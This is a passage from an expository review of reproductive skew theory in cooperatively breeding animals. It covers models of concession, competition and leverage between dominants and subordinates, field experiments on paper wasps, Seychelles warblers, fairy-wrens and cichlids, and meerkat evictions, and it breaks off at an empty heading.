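Dominants can also threaten to attack. In *Dinoponera quadriceps*, an ant without a separate queen caste, the dominant female smears a challenger with a chemical, and other workers then seize the marked ant and hold it down. The challenger faces several opponents, so the dominant risks little.

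Cant and Johnstone suggested that much routine aggression may serve to make threats believable. A subordinate would gain by exaggerating its readiness to leave, and a dominant by exaggerating its readiness to evict, so signals that require no effort or risk should have little effect. A chase or a temporary expulsion is more convincing. Changing the animals' outside options should therefore change the aggression if it serves this function, but not if it is just how they compete over shares of breeding.

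### Can animals concede and compete at the same time?

Before the threat model, theorists had tried to combine concessions with a tug-of-war. In Johnstone's 2000 version, each animal first guarantees the other the minimum share it needs, and they then compete over the rest. But Johnstone calculated these minimums from what the group would produce without competition. If the group would raise six offspring, a one-sixth share is enough to keep a subordinate that could raise one alone. If competition reduces the total to 5.5, the same share is only 0.92 offspring, less than the subordinate could raise alone.

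In 2006, Reeve and Shen proposed the bordered tug-of-war model to solve this problem. Each animal concedes part of the breeding and competes for the rest. At equilibrium, neither animal can do better by changing only its own effort, and each gets exactly what it would get if the two separated.

Cant and Johnstone objected that competition must then use up the entire benefit of living together. In the example, the pair could raise six offspring but would raise only five, four for the dominant and one for the subordinate. Both would do better by conceding less and fighting less.

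Their proof follows from this point. If the dominant always concedes just enough to keep an unrelated subordinate, then the harder it competes, the more it must concede to make up for what the subordinate loses. The subordinate's payoff stays fixed at xs, and the dominant gets k(1 − ed − es) − xs. Competing reduces this amount, so the dominant always gains by competing a little less and conceding a little less. No combination of a concession and a contest can therefore be stable. The same conclusion holds when the two are related, although the arithmetic differs.

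Shen and Reeve answered the critics in 2010 with a series of models they called the general bordered tug-of-war. Nonacs replied the same year in *Bordered tug-of-war models are neither general nor predictive of reproductive skew*. He argued that the bordered strategy cannot spread in a population whose members only compete or only concede, and that animals that concede less and compete less can easily displace it. Reeve and Shen did not give up the framework, but the case against it is strong, because the critics assume only that competition wastes offspring and that animals can adjust both their efforts and their concessions.

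The dispute affects how biologists interpret the evidence. Most studies that tested whether skew varies with relatedness or competitive ability found no relationship. According to Nonacs, only one variant of the bordered tug-of-war predicts that result. If that model fails, the null results count against skew theory instead of supporting part of it.

### Do weaker animals fight harder?

The simple tug-of-war model predicts that the subordinate always puts more into the contest than the dominant, and that the weaker it is, the more it puts in (see the table above). Reeve and colleagues called this rather counterintuitive. The dominant already has most of the offspring, so it loses more when competition reduces the total, while a weak subordinate has little to lose.

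Nonacs and Hager think this prediction is obviously inconsistent with what biologists see in cooperative groups, as is the claim that unrelated animals always waste half of their potential output. They note that researchers have hardly ever tested either one, although both follow from the model as directly as the predictions about relatedness that do get tested.

Nonacs and Hager trace the problem to the original model's assumption that an animal's pull is proportional to its effort, which means even a very small effort brings some reward. Reeve and colleagues had tried raising effort to different powers and found that relatedness still made little difference to skew. Nonacs and Hager instead used S-shaped curves, on which a small effort achieves almost nothing, a moderate effort brings a large reward and further effort adds little. In one of their two cases, both animals compete in the same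 way, but the dominant is stronger. In the other, the animals use different means, as when a subordinate works less and the dominant responds with aggression.

With these curves, either animal may put in more effort, or the subordinate may give up. The dominant's share may rise or fall with relatedness. The range of conditions under which a subordinate holds back to avoid eviction can expand greatly or disappear. Under some conditions the animals never settle on a steady level of effort. The subordinate increases its effort and the dominant matches it, until the subordinate does best by quitting. The dominant then relaxes, and the subordinate starts again.

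Nobody has measured these curves in a real species, so a modeller could choose one to fit almost any result. This makes the tug-of-war model less useful for making precise predictions.

More recent models represent fighting in greater detail. In *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, simulated animals fight, learn from the results and receive matings according to rank, with the inequality between ranks fixed in advance. *Effects of local versus global competition on reproductive skew* (Leimar and Bshary, 2022) lets that inequality evolve. Once a hierarchy has formed, dominants can interfere with subordinates' mating or feeding, though this also puts the dominants at some disadvantage. The strength of this interference is an inherited trait. The simulated populations contained 500 groups, each with eight competing animals, and evolved for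 5,000 generations.

Interference became strong when competition was local, meaning that a group produced the same number of young however its members divided the breeding. Males may be close to this situation in species where females determine how many young a group has. A male that prevents a rival from mating then leaves more of the group's young for himself and others to sire. Interference almost vanished when competition was global, meaning that stopping a subordinate from breeding mostly lowered the group's output.

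In these simulations, low-ranking animals generally suffered more damage than high-ranking ones. Middle-ranking animals tended to fight most, and many at the bottom gave up early. Port and Cant's tug-of-war model for male primates instead predicts that dominants invest more in conflict. The contrast is inexact, because a weak animal can suffer more damage than its opponent without investing more.

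Leimar and Bshary also simulated subordinates that are hard to suppress, by making interference much more harmful to the dominant and less effective. Interference then evolved to near zero, even when competition was fully local. Dominant male primates may face this difficulty when several females are fertile at once, because one male cannot guard them all. The simulated groups contained no relatives, and Leimar and Bshary found little direct evidence of the extent to which competition is local in real species.

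## Does being needed earn a subordinate a better share?

One might expect a dominant to treat a subordinate better the more it gains from the subordinate's help. In the concession model, where the dominant has full control of breeding, it has no reason to. For unrelated animals, the smallest share that keeps the subordinate in the group is pmin = xs/k. Multiplying this by the group's output gives the subordinate's number of offspring:

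k·pmin = k × (xs/k) = xs

The number of offspring the subordinate has doesn't depend on how many the group raises. If the pair could raise twelve offspring instead of six, and the subordinate's prospects of breeding on its own stayed the same, its share would halve. It would still have one offspring, while the dominant would go from five to eleven.

Other ways of dividing the offspring give very different results. One is to split the surplus equally, where the surplus is the number of offspring the two animals raise together minus the number they would raise apart. The subordinate then gets the one offspring it would raise alone plus half the surplus. With six offspring, the surplus is one (6 − 4 − 1) and the subordinate gets 1.5. With twelve, the surplus is seven and it gets 4.5. In the restraint model, the subordinate controls breeding and takes the most that the dominant will tolerate,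 so it gets all six of the extra offspring when the total rises from six to twelve.

| Rule | Subordinate's offspring, k = 6 | Subordinate's offspring, k = 12 | Dominant's offspring, k = 6 | Dominant's offspring, k = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant has full control | 1 | 1 | 5 | 11 |
| Equal split of the surplus | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Subordinate has full control | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

These figures are illustrative and do not come from any particular species. In the larger group, the subordinate's help is worth eight offspring to the dominant, but under the first rule the subordinate cannot use this to get a larger share. It can withhold help only by leaving, and it would then have one offspring, so a threat to leave unless it gets two is not credible.

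Kokko, Johnstone and Wright (2002), in *The evolution of parental and alloparental effort in cooperatively breeding groups*, pointed out that most models had treated staying and helping as a single decision, by assuming that a subordinate raises the group's output just by staying. In real groups, a subordinate may be able to stay but work less, or leave to help another dominant. Being needed improves a subordinate's position only if it can withhold its help.

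### Leverage and competition

In 2002 the primatologist Rebecca Lewis distinguished two sources of power. Dominance comes from superior force, while leverage comes from having something that the other party needs and cannot take by force. A large male can use force to take fruit from a smaller female, but in species where males cannot force copulation, she has leverage over him because he needs her cooperation to mate. *The centennial of the pecking order*, a review of dominance research, cites Lewis's later argument that strength, aggression and fighting do not fully explain power.

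Leverage also depends on how easily the other party can find a replacement. Noë and Hammerstein (1994), in *Biological markets*, built a theory of cooperation around this point. They considered exchanges in which neither side can take what it wants by force or drive off its rivals, so animals compete for partners by offering more. In their invented example, a snake guards a desert nest, and a bird that lays its own eggs there shades the snake's eggs with its tail. Two of the snake's eggs survive without a bird, four with a short-tailed bird, and six with a long-tailed one. The bird can raise six young in a guarded nest and none elsewhere, but growing a short tail means the equivalent of one fewer egg, and growing a long tail three fewer.

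If only one bird applies, the snake does best by accepting it, whatever the length of its tail, because even a short tail doubles the number of surviving eggs. The bird therefore grows a short tail and ends up with five.

When two birds compete for the same nest, the snake can pick the one with the longer tail. Two short-tailed birds would each have an even chance of the nest and an average payoff of two (half of six, minus one). A long-tailed bird competing with a short-tailed one is sure of the nest and gets three, so both birds grow long tails, and their average payoff falls to zero (half of six, minus three). The snake still needs a bird as much as before, but doesn't need either one in particular because it can take the other.

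An experiment on wild vervet monkeys found a similar effect. *Biological trade and markets* (Hammerstein and Noë, 2016) describes how researchers made a low-ranking female the only one who could provide food to her group. Other monkeys groomed her in return. When the researchers gave a second female the same ability, the benefits to the first fell significantly. The monkeys still wanted the food, but they could now get it from someone else.

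Competition among dominants should help subordinates for the same reason. Suppose two dominants would each raise four offspring alone and six with a helper, and only one unrelated subordinate is available. Either dominant gains if it secures the subordinate by conceding fewer than two offspring. If one concedes a single offspring, the other can attract the subordinate by conceding slightly more, and the bidding can continue until the subordinate gets two. If a dominant with a helper could raise twelve, the bidding could reach eight. The subordinate still gets only its outside option, which is now the rival dominant's offer and so rises with the value of the subordinate's help. If there were three subordinates, one would be left over and would accept a single offspring, so the others could not hold out for more.

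This bidding requires animals to compare partners. When comparison takes a lot of time or effort, Noë and Hammerstein found a second stable outcome, in which the animals choosing partners accept poor offers and those making the offers have no reason to improve them.

### Paying for effort that the dominant cannot force

A subordinate may have leverage even when no one else is competing for its help, if the dominant cannot control how hard it works. Bowles and Hammerstein (2023), in *A biological employment model of reproductive inequality*, adapted an economic model of employers and workers to this situation. An employer who can measure each worker's output need pay only enough to attract workers. When effort is hard to measure, the pay must also give them a reason to work, and the most profitable wage can then exceed what they could get elsewhere. The model excludes direct force, which an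 employer might use on enslaved workers.

Their examples are two North American songbirds, the purple martin and the lazuli bunting. An older male lets a yearling male settle beside him. The yearling attracts a female, who mates with both males, and he then helps feed the brood. He apparently cannot tell which chicks are his, so he also feeds the older male's chicks. But the more of the brood the older male sires, the less the yearling gains from feeding it.

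The model assumes that the older male moves first, by determining the fraction c of the brood that the yearling sires. The yearling then chooses how much to feed. Let f be the number of young that his feeding raises. Feeding exposes him to predators, and the expected loss of future offspring grows with the square of his effort, as a·f², where a measures the danger. His payoff is

c·f − a·f²

An extra unit of feeding brings him c and costs him 2a·f. He does best where the two are equal, which gives f = c/(2a), so a yearling that sires twice as much of the brood feeds it twice as much. The older male gets the rest of the brood:

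(1 − c)·f = c(1 − c)/(2a)

This is largest when c is one half. The next table sets a at 1/16 to give round numbers.

| Yearling's fraction of the brood (c) | Young raised | Older male's young | Yearling's young | Yearling's payoff after the danger of feeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 4 |

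An older male that sired the whole brood would gain nothing, because the yearling would not feed the young. Raising the yearling's share from a quarter to a half cuts the older male's share from three quarters to a half but doubles the number of young, so the older male sires more young overall. If the yearling's share rises above a half, the older male loses more from his smaller share than he gains from the larger brood.

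The yearling gets a payoff of 1 even if he has nowhere else to breed, whereas an unrelated subordinate with no other option gets nothing in the concession model. The yearling's outside option matters only when it is worth more than 1, because the older male must then concede more than half of the brood to attract him. If the yearling could get 2.25 elsewhere, he would need three quarters of the brood. If he could get 4, he would need the whole brood, and the older male would gain nothing from his presence.

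In this model, a subordinate benefits from being more useful. If feeding were half as dangerous, the yearling would still sire half the brood, but he would raise twice as many young and both males would gain twice as much from the arrangement.

The outcome is still very unequal. The older male also breeds with his own mate, which is worth another 4, so he ends up with 6 and the yearling with 1. Bowles and Hammerstein measure this inequality with a Gini coefficient, which here runs from 0 to 1, and get 0.71. They compare this with wealth inequality in many modern economies.

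Both males could do better with a binding agreement. If the yearling sired 55% of the brood and raised 4.5 young, the older male would get 2.03 instead of 2, and the yearling 1.21 instead of 1. But once the older male had conceded 55%, the yearling would do best to raise only 4.4 young. That would leave the older male with 1.98, so he does better to concede only half.

Kokko and colleagues suggested that when subordinates breed in long-lived species, the dominant probably lacks control over breeding. Bowles and Hammerstein show that a dominant could control breeding and still share it, if it cannot control the subordinate's work. Their evidence that any bird does this is thin. Yearling martins lose much of their paternity to older males, but that would happen whether or not the older males held back to make them work harder. Female martins also seek matings with older males, so the females'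 choices may determine how the males share the brood. The model leaves out those choices and assumes that a yearling can estimate how much of the brood is his and adjust his feeding accordingly.

### When the subordinate pays

A subordinate can also help in return for the dominant's tolerating it in the group, an arrangement called pay-to-stay. Kokko and colleagues produced the first formal model of this. In the model, the subordinate inherits the territory if the dominant dies, so it may gain by staying even without breeding. If it doesn't help, its presence lowers the group's output, for instance because it eats food that the young need. Helping makes up for this but lowers the subordinate's chance of surviving to inherit.

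The dominant evicts a subordinate that helps less than a required amount, which Kokko and colleagues call rent. If this is more than the subordinate would give voluntarily, it still gives the required amount unless leaving would be better. In one of their examples, an idle subordinate lowers the group's output by 0.2. An unrelated subordinate would give nothing voluntarily, so the dominant requires it to contribute 0.2, just enough to offset the harm. A subordinate with a relatedness of 0.25 would contribute 0.248 voluntarily, so the dominant need not demand anything.

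Relatives and strangers may therefore work about equally hard for different reasons. In the European paper wasp *Polistes dominula*, nearly a third of the females that start a nest together are unrelated to the dominant. *Unrelated Helpers in a Primitively Eusocial Wasp* (Leadbeater, Carruthers and colleagues, 2010) found that these females foraged and defended the nest no differently from related ones. That result is consistent with strangers helping so that they are allowed to stay and relatives helping voluntarily, but also with the wasps being unable to recognise their relatives.

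In the model, rent is most likely when subordinates are unrelated, survive well from year to year and would do considerable harm if idle. Breeding elsewhere must also be difficult enough to make a place in the group worth the rent.

Subordinates would often do much more work to stay in the group than the dominant can make them do. Some relatives should even accept a workload that would kill them. But if a subordinate's help outweighs the harm of its presence, the dominant would lose by evicting it for not doing more. The subordinate can therefore ignore the threat of eviction, as in the threat models of Cant and Johnstone. Its usefulness protects it only against eviction, however. Kokko and colleagues note that a dominant might extract more work if it could punish a subordinate without driving it out.

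Which party has to make concessions thus depends partly on what the dominant can observe and withdraw. A dominant that can see who is idle, and can replace them or do without them, can require subordinates to help in return for staying in the group. If it cannot enforce effort, it may have to share breeding to get any help. Bowles and Hammerstein point out that both parties can gain from the same arrangement. In the songbird example, the older male gets 2 more than he would without the yearling, and a yearling who could get 0.5 elsewhere gets 0.5 more than that.

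### Better alternatives for paper wasps

If subordinates work in exchange for group membership, those with better alternatives should work less. Grinsted and Field (2017), in *Market forces influence helping behaviour in cooperatively breeding paper wasps*, tested this on *Polistes dominula* in southern Spain, where thousands of females start nests along cactus hedges each spring. One female in each group lays most or all of the eggs. The others do nearly all the foraging, which is dangerous and lowers their chance of surviving to inherit the nest.

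Grinsted and Field first checked that subordinates could nest elsewhere. They removed whole nests and released a single female from each. Of 32 females that had recently joined their nests, at least 24 joined another group or founded a nest with others. So did 17 of 34 established subordinates. Only one recent joiner and one established subordinate nested alone.

They then changed the alternatives available to wasps on 43 nests that they left untouched. The nests were spread over nine sections of hedge, three per treatment. In the control sections they removed nothing. In the second treatment they aimed to remove most of the surrounding nests with all their residents, which freed nesting sites. In the third they did the same but released one female from each removed nest, which also provided possible partners. They measured foraging mainly by how often subordinates were away from the nest.

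Subordinates foraged significantly less in sections with both free sites and free partners than in the control sections (P = 0.0011; chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 900 experiments). They also brought back fewer balls of food. Free sites alone made no significant difference (P = 0.23), which makes sense because lone nests usually fail in this species, so a wasp needs a partner to make good use of a vacant site.

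The released females could have had the opposite effect, because dominants could have recruited them as helpers and replaced the existing ones more easily. Grinsted and Field had allowed for either result in advance, so the drop in foraging was a less demanding test of market theory than it may seem. The released females' behavior supports Grinsted and Field's interpretation, since 18 started new nests and only nine joined the nests under observation.

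Removing nests also left more prey for the remaining wasps, which might have let them spend less time hunting. But easier hunting should have let them collect the same amount of food in less time, and they brought home less. The two removal treatments also had different effects, although they thinned the nests to a similar extent. A more serious weakness is that the statistical tests treated each nest as a separate data point, although each treatment covered only three sections of hedge. Wasps in the same section may have shared local conditions unrelated to the treatment.

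A companion study, Grinsted and Field (2017), *Biological markets in cooperative breeders*, examined how good the alternatives to staying were. A subordinate's real outside option was another group that could use its help. Of 21 recent joiners that lost their first nest and whose later rank was known, six became the dominant breeder in their next group. On average, displaced joiners reached similar ranks and had as many sisters with them as joiners that kept their first choice. More than 90% of lone nests at the site fail, so a model that takes nesting alone as the outside option would put xs close to zero and overestimate how much work a subordinate should accept.

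Helpers were also hard to replace. When the researchers removed joiners from 16 nests, too few new ones arrived to make up the loss. But newcomers still seemed to have to work for their place in the nest. They brought back more valuable material for the time they spent foraging than established subordinates did. Those that later became dominant had worked less hard than those that stayed subordinate, the opposite of what we would expect if they were building up a nest they hoped to take over.

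The hedge experiment measured how much subordinates worked but did not test whether those with better alternatives also laid more of the eggs. A dominant wasp can let a helper do less without giving up any breeding, so being needed may reduce a subordinate's work without changing reproductive skew.

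## What keeps subordinates from leaving?

In many species, subordinates that raise few or no young of their own stay in the group for years. In 1982, Emlen proposed that they stay because their alternatives are poor, an idea called the ecological-constraints hypothesis. Other animals may already occupy every good territory, mates may be scarce, and traveling in search of either may be dangerous. Even an animal that finds both a territory and a mate may have little chance of raising young without helpers. Each obstacle lowers xs, the number of offspring that a subordinate would have on average if it left.

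A rival account, the benefits-of-philopatry hypothesis, emphasises the advantages of staying where one was born (philopatry). A good territory, protection, relatives to help and a chance of inheriting could make staying attractive even when a subordinate has somewhere else to go. Komdeur, Burke and Dugdale (2016), in *Seychelles warblers*, argue that the two hypotheses differ only in how much weight they give to the costs of leaving and the benefits of staying.

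A safe home and a crowded neighbourhood both reduce the share of breeding a subordinate can demand. An unrelated subordinate that would otherwise need a concession of one offspring to stay will accept half of one now if living at home improves its survival by enough to be worth the other half later. A dominant can take away the safe home by evicting the subordinate, but it usually has no control over how crowded the neighbourhood is.

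### Warblers on empty islands

The best-known experiment grew out of an effort to save the Seychelles warbler, a small insect-eating bird. By the 1960s, the species survived only on Cousin, an island of 0.29 square kilometres. Conservationists restored the forest, and since 1982 about 320 adults have shared about 110 territories. Each territory has one dominant pair, so roughly 100 adults have no breeding position.

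In 1988 and 1990, Jan Komdeur and his colleagues moved 29 warblers to each of two nearby islands that had none. All of them bred as independent pairs. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the move had also separated the birds from their families and food was so plentiful that they could breed all year.

Young birds that hatched on the new islands provide a better test, because they had a home to stay in. Komdeur (1995), in *Transfer experiments of Seychelles warblers to new islands*, found no cooperative breeding at first. Once warblers had occupied all the best areas, young hatched there began to stay as helpers, although poorer territories still had vacancies. As helpers accumulated on the good territories, each gained less by staying, and some then left, even for poor territories.

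The transfers also opened up vacancies on Cousin, which subordinates filled immediately. At first, the new breeders came only from territories no better than the vacant ones, so subordinates had been waiting for a territory good enough to leave home for.

The breeding figures suggested why.

| Group | Fledglings per year |
|---|---|
| Pair alone on a poor territory | 0.19 |
| Pair alone on a good territory | 0.85 |
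| Pair with one helper on a good territory | 1.62 |

A helper on a good territory seemed to add 0.77 fledglings a year. If these were its full siblings, they would be worth as much to it as 0.77 offspring of its own, about four times what it could expect on a poor territory.

Genetic tests later undermined this calculation. Males from other territories sire about 40% of the young, and several females may lay in one nest, so a subordinate living at home is related to the nestlings by only 0.13 on average. The 0.77 extra fledglings are therefore worth 0.77 × 0.13/0.5, or 0.2 offspring, almost exactly what the bird would get by breeding on a poor territory. But many of the helpers were also breeding. About 44% of subordinate females lay in the dominant pair's nest in any given breeding attempt, so some of the extra fledglings were probably their own. Komdeur and colleagues now think that subordinates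 of both sexes gain more from their own young than from helping relatives.

Crowding isn't the whole explanation either. Cooperative breeding appeared on Cousin in 1973, well before the warblers had filled the island.

### Vacancies that helpers ignore

Researchers can also create vacancies by removing breeders. In 1990, Stephen Pruett-Jones and Michael Lewis did this with superb fairy-wrens, small Australian birds whose helpers are mostly male. When they removed a breeding male, a helper from a nearby group soon took his place, but only if a breeding female was still there. They concluded that shortages of both females and territories kept helpers from leaving.

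Brouwer and Cockburn (2020), in *Experimental vacancies do not induce settlement despite habitat saturation*, questioned this kind of evidence after studying birds of the same genus. They emptied seven territories by moving every resident more than 10 kilometres away. On seven others, they removed only the males or only the females, to confirm that a vacancy could prompt a subordinate to move. Subordinates were reluctant to settle in the empty territories, although the area had plenty of potential mates.

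Brouwer and Cockburn suggest that subordinates avoid good habitat after a whole group suddenly disappears because the disappearance might look like the work of a predator. They think this could also explain earlier findings that biologists had taken as evidence for ecological constraints. In the 1990 experiment, for example, an empty territory may have seemed dangerous as well as lacking a mate. Either way, a subordinate stays home because of how good its options appear, which may differ from how good they are.

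Males do not always fill a breeding vacancy, even when a female is available. *Delayed dispersal in splendid fairywrens* describes a 2024 study of a related species in which researchers created 14 breeding vacancies for males. Males filled only half of them, after about three days on average. Males from nearby groups visited all 14 territories, so the unfilled vacancies had not gone unnoticed. Birds that had been helpers did better in their first year of breeding, which suggests that waiting has a benefit. Those that helped for more years also survived longer, but this is harder to interpret, because a bird that lives longer has more years in which to help.

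*Source Population Response When Florida Scrub‐Jay Family Groups Are Removed for Translocation*, published in 2025, reports that Florida scrub-jays colonised 11 of 13 emptied territories before the next breeding season, usually within two weeks. Neighbouring family groups took eight of these, and members of neighbouring groups formed new groups on only two. Established groups may therefore take a vacant territory before a subordinate can settle there.

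Disease can also open breeding vacancies. In a long-term study of golden jackals, *Reproductive options in cooperatively breeding golden jackals (Canis aureus)* (2025), the average number of breeding places available per competitor rose from 0.130 before parvovirus reached the population to 0.421 afterwards. Later generations could thus face very different outside options in the same landscape.

### Dangerous journeys

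The danger of travelling to a vacant breeding site can keep a subordinate in its group. *Neolamprologus pulcher*, a cichlid fish from Lake Tanganyika, lives in groups in which smaller fish help a breeding pair. Ralph Bergmüller and colleagues reported in 2005 that helpers would leave and breed when they had access to vacant breeding sites. *Predation risk is an ecological constraint for helper dispersal* (Heg, Bachar and colleagues, 2004) tested the effect of danger using large underwater cages, each built around two or three group territories. Some cages contained large predators, some medium-sized ones and the rest none. The larger the predators, the less helpers dispersed and the closer they stayed to their shelters.

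The predators made leaving more dangerous and a group's protection more valuable. The number of adults defending the group changed how much harm the predators did, so the experiment supports both hypotheses. Heg, Heg-Bachar and colleagues (2008) point out in *Experimentally induced helper dispersal in colonially breeding cooperative cichlids* that colonies of this species and a close relative can be densely packed even where apparently suitable breeding habitat surrounds them.

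Similarly, *Repeated cyclone events reveal potential causes of sociality in coral-dwelling Gobiodon fishes* (2018) found groups of gobies living near vacant corals after storms, and little evidence that a lack of habitat kept them together. In clownfish, distance seems to matter. *Ecological and social constraints combine to promote evolution of non-breeding strategies* (2020) reports an experiment that placed alternative anemones half a metre and then five metres from 32 groups. Non-breeders were willing to move when the journey was less risky.

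In 2017, Sheng-Feng Shen, Emlen and others combined the two hypotheses in their dual benefits framework, which separates the benefits of holding a scarce resource, such as a good territory, from the benefits of acting together, such as driving off predators. The warblers on good territories mainly illustrate resource defence, and the cichlids facing predators illustrate collective action. The distinction affects a subordinate's leverage, because a dominant that holds a good territory may be able to manage without subordinates, while one that relies on them for defence against predators is worse off if they leave.

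### A place in the queue

A subordinate that has no young this year may still gain by waiting to inherit. Suppose that a breeder raises one offspring a year, and that every adult faces the same constant risk of death and can expect to live five more years. Inheriting the territory is then worth five offspring. The first animal in the queue has an even chance of outliving the breeder, so its place is worth 2.5 offspring. The second has a one-in-three chance of outliving both animals ahead of it.

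| Place in the queue | Chance of inheriting | Expected offspring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 1 |

If an animal that left could expect 1.1 offspring over its lifetime, the first three subordinates should stay even with no share of the current breeding, while the fourth should leave. *Reproductive skew theory extended* (Ragsdale, 1999) added inheritance to the skew models and showed that a dominant could sometimes monopolise breeding even when its subordinates were unrelated to it, or when living together did not raise the group's output.

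These expected payoffs can easily fall too low to keep subordinates from leaving. If subordinates die twice as fast as breeders, the first in the queue has only a one-in-three chance of outliving the breeder, and its place is worth 1.67 offspring. If outsiders also take half of all vacancies and drive the subordinate away, that falls to 0.83, and even the first in the queue should leave. Waiting also stops being worthwhile if the dominant is likely to evict the subordinate before it can inherit.

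Inheriting a breeding position is much more common in some species than in others. Subordinate purple-crowned fairy-wrens produce only 1.8% of the young, but *Best of both worlds* (2023) reports that birds obtain 20% of breeding positions by inheriting them and another 7% by splitting off part of the group's territory. The 20% and 7% are shares of all breeding positions, so an individual subordinate's chance of getting one in these ways could be lower or higher. Among 219 subordinate Seychelles warblers, only 3.7% inherited the territory where they hatched.

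An animal can also use home as a base while it looks for vacancies elsewhere. Kingma, Bebbington and colleagues (2016), in *Delayed dispersal and the costs and benefits of different routes*, noted that researchers had generally ignored this option and compared only staying at home with leaving for good. Kokko and Ekman (2002), in *Delayed Dispersal as a Route to Breeding*, had included it in a model of when a subordinate should leave to become a floater, an animal that wanders without a territory. The first in the queue should leave if

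b·TF/mF > (a + TS)/mS

Here TF is the number of territories where a floater can watch for vacancies, and TS is the number that a subordinate can watch besides its own. Floaters die at rate mF and subordinates at rate mS. A top-ranking subordinate's ability to win a vacancy in a neighbouring territory is set at 1. Relative to that, b is a floater's ability to win any vacancy, and a is the top-ranking subordinate's ability to win one in its own territory.

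In one example, a floater watches three territories and has a death rate of 0.3, while a subordinate watches two and has a death rate of 0.1. With b = 0.8 and a = 1.5, the left side is 0.8 × 3/0.3 = 8 and the right side is 3.5/0.1 = 35, so the first subordinate in the queue should stay. If each subordinate is half as good at winning vacancies as the one ranked above it, up to eight should stay. If subordinates couldn't move to neighbouring territories, only three should stay.

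The number of competitors for each vacancy does not appear in the formula because crowding reduces a floater's and a subordinate's chances in the same proportion. Animals have to wait only when they outnumber the territories, but further crowding does not necessarily make waiting at home any better than floating. Kokko and Ekman therefore consider "ecological constraint" too broad a term to predict much.

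Their result also helps to clarify the life-history hypothesis, which links cooperative breeding to long lives. When breeders live long, vacancies are rare. About 84% of adult Seychelles warblers survive each year, so if breeders survive at that rate, about 35 of Cousin's 220 breeding positions fall vacant annually. At 50% survival, 110 would. But halving the death rates of both floaters and subordinates doubles both sides of the formula, so it doesn't change whether a subordinate should stay or leave. Long lives therefore help to explain why subordinates have to wait for a vacancy, but they wait at home because they survive better there than they would as floaters.

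Young Siberian jays seem to stay with their parents because the parents favour them, which improves their survival. Those that stay do not help at the nest and rarely gain much from inheritance, and those that leave find it easier to get a territory. Kokko and Ekman nevertheless predicted from the survival benefit that one or two offspring of the same sex would stay, which fits the group sizes seen in the wild.

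Nonacs (2019), in *Reproductive skew in cooperative breeding*, cites a growing number of studies in which helpers that stayed probably had lower fitness than they would have had alone. His simulations suggest that cooperative breeding may first evolve through a combination of scarce sites, choice among those sites and parents that manipulate their offspring into helping. For instance, a dominant parent could cause a subordinate's weak position by producing offspring that compete poorly.

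A mother may also do best by keeping a fixed number of offspring at home, even if they don't help her or survive any better for staying. *The evolution of cooperative breeding in family groups* (2025) shows this in a model where siblings compete with one another for vacancies, so sending out another offspring is less valuable to her.

### Does a subordinate that can't leave get less?

These experiments mostly measured whether animals left. Under the concession model, a dominant should also take more of the breeding when its subordinates have nowhere to go. A subordinate that stays because every territory is occupied could still breed as much as before if the dominant cannot prevent it.

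In *Experimental manipulation of ecological constraints influences conflict but not cooperation*, Branconi, Wong and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing how outside options affect relations within a group. They filmed each of 18 groups of humbug damselfish (204 fish in total) on the Great Barrier Reef, with and without a vacant coral two metres away. Emlen's hypothesis predicted more conflict and less cooperation when the coral was there, because subordinates with somewhere else to go should demand more.

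The vacant coral was associated with more conflict in larger groups and on larger home corals, but with less conflict where groups had many neighbouring groups. Submissive and friendly behaviour did not change. Fish from 22% of the groups visited the coral, but none settled there. The researchers scored only 30 minutes of each film and used the same piece of coral throughout, so the fish may have needed more time or a better alternative. They also did not measure which fish bred.

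So far, there is little evidence for the further claim that better options elsewhere change how a group divides breeding. Heg, Bergmüller and colleagues (2006), in *Cichlids do not adjust reproductive skew*, reported no such change in cichlids, a result that Cant and Johnstone's threat model could explain. On Cousin Island, about 100 adult warblers have no breeding position of their own, yet nearly half of the subordinate females lay in the dominant pair's nest in any given breeding attempt.

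## How do dominant mammals stop subordinates from breeding?

Many subordinate mammals are less free to breed at home than Seychelles warblers, because the dominant female attacks them, drives them out of the group or kills their young. These methods take time and energy, and she may lose some helpers, so they benefit her only if the subordinates' breeding would harm her more. In other species, subordinates don't breed even though no one visibly prevents them. They may be avoiding punishment, or their only possible mates at home may be close relatives.

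Dominant female meerkats produce more than 80% of the pups that survive to independence, according to *Exceptional endocrine profiles characterise the meerkat*. Subordinates routinely become pregnant, so the dominant female maintains her near-monopoly largely by making those pregnancies fail or killing the pups.

### Eviction in meerkats

During the second half of her pregnancy, a dominant meerkat commonly drives subordinate females out of the group, for three weeks on average. *Dominant meerkats render rivals infertile* (2006) summarises research by Andrew Young and colleagues on how eviction affects these females. She usually evicts the females most likely to compete with her: those of breeding age, older ones and those already pregnant. They suffer repeated attacks and chases throughout the eviction. Their stress hormones rise sharply, they conceive less often and they abort more often.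 The dominant lets them back only after she has given birth.

Eviction at this stage protects the dominant female's pups in two ways. Subordinates produce fewer pups to compete with hers for the limited number of helpers. It also removes pregnant subordinates, which kill other females' pups, including hers. Subordinate meerkats can therefore seriously harm the dominant without challenging her position.

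The finding surprised specialists. Wendy Saltzman, who studies reproduction in cooperative breeders, told Nature (2006) that subordinate females in these species normally seem to restrain their own breeding. She called the meerkat study the first good evidence that dominant animals in a cooperatively breeding species use stress from aggression to stop subordinates from breeding.

Subordinate female meerkats are under this stress only some of the time. A six-year study, *Social conflict and costs of cooperation in meerkats*, found that they had more of the stress hormone cortisol when the dominant female was pregnant. Between evictions, their stress hormones are about as low as the dominant's, but their oestrogen is still low, so stress cannot be the only thing that keeps them from breeding.

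Competition over breeding seems to explain the evictions better than competition over food. Dubuc, English and colleagues (2017), in *Increased food availability raises eviction rate in a cooperative breeding mammal*, examined 20 years of records and also gave pregnant dominants extra food. Well-fed dominants evicted subordinates more often, when they should have been more tolerant if the purpose of eviction were to leave more food for themselves. The result also suggests that a dominant needs spare energy to keep other females away.

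### What the dominant gains

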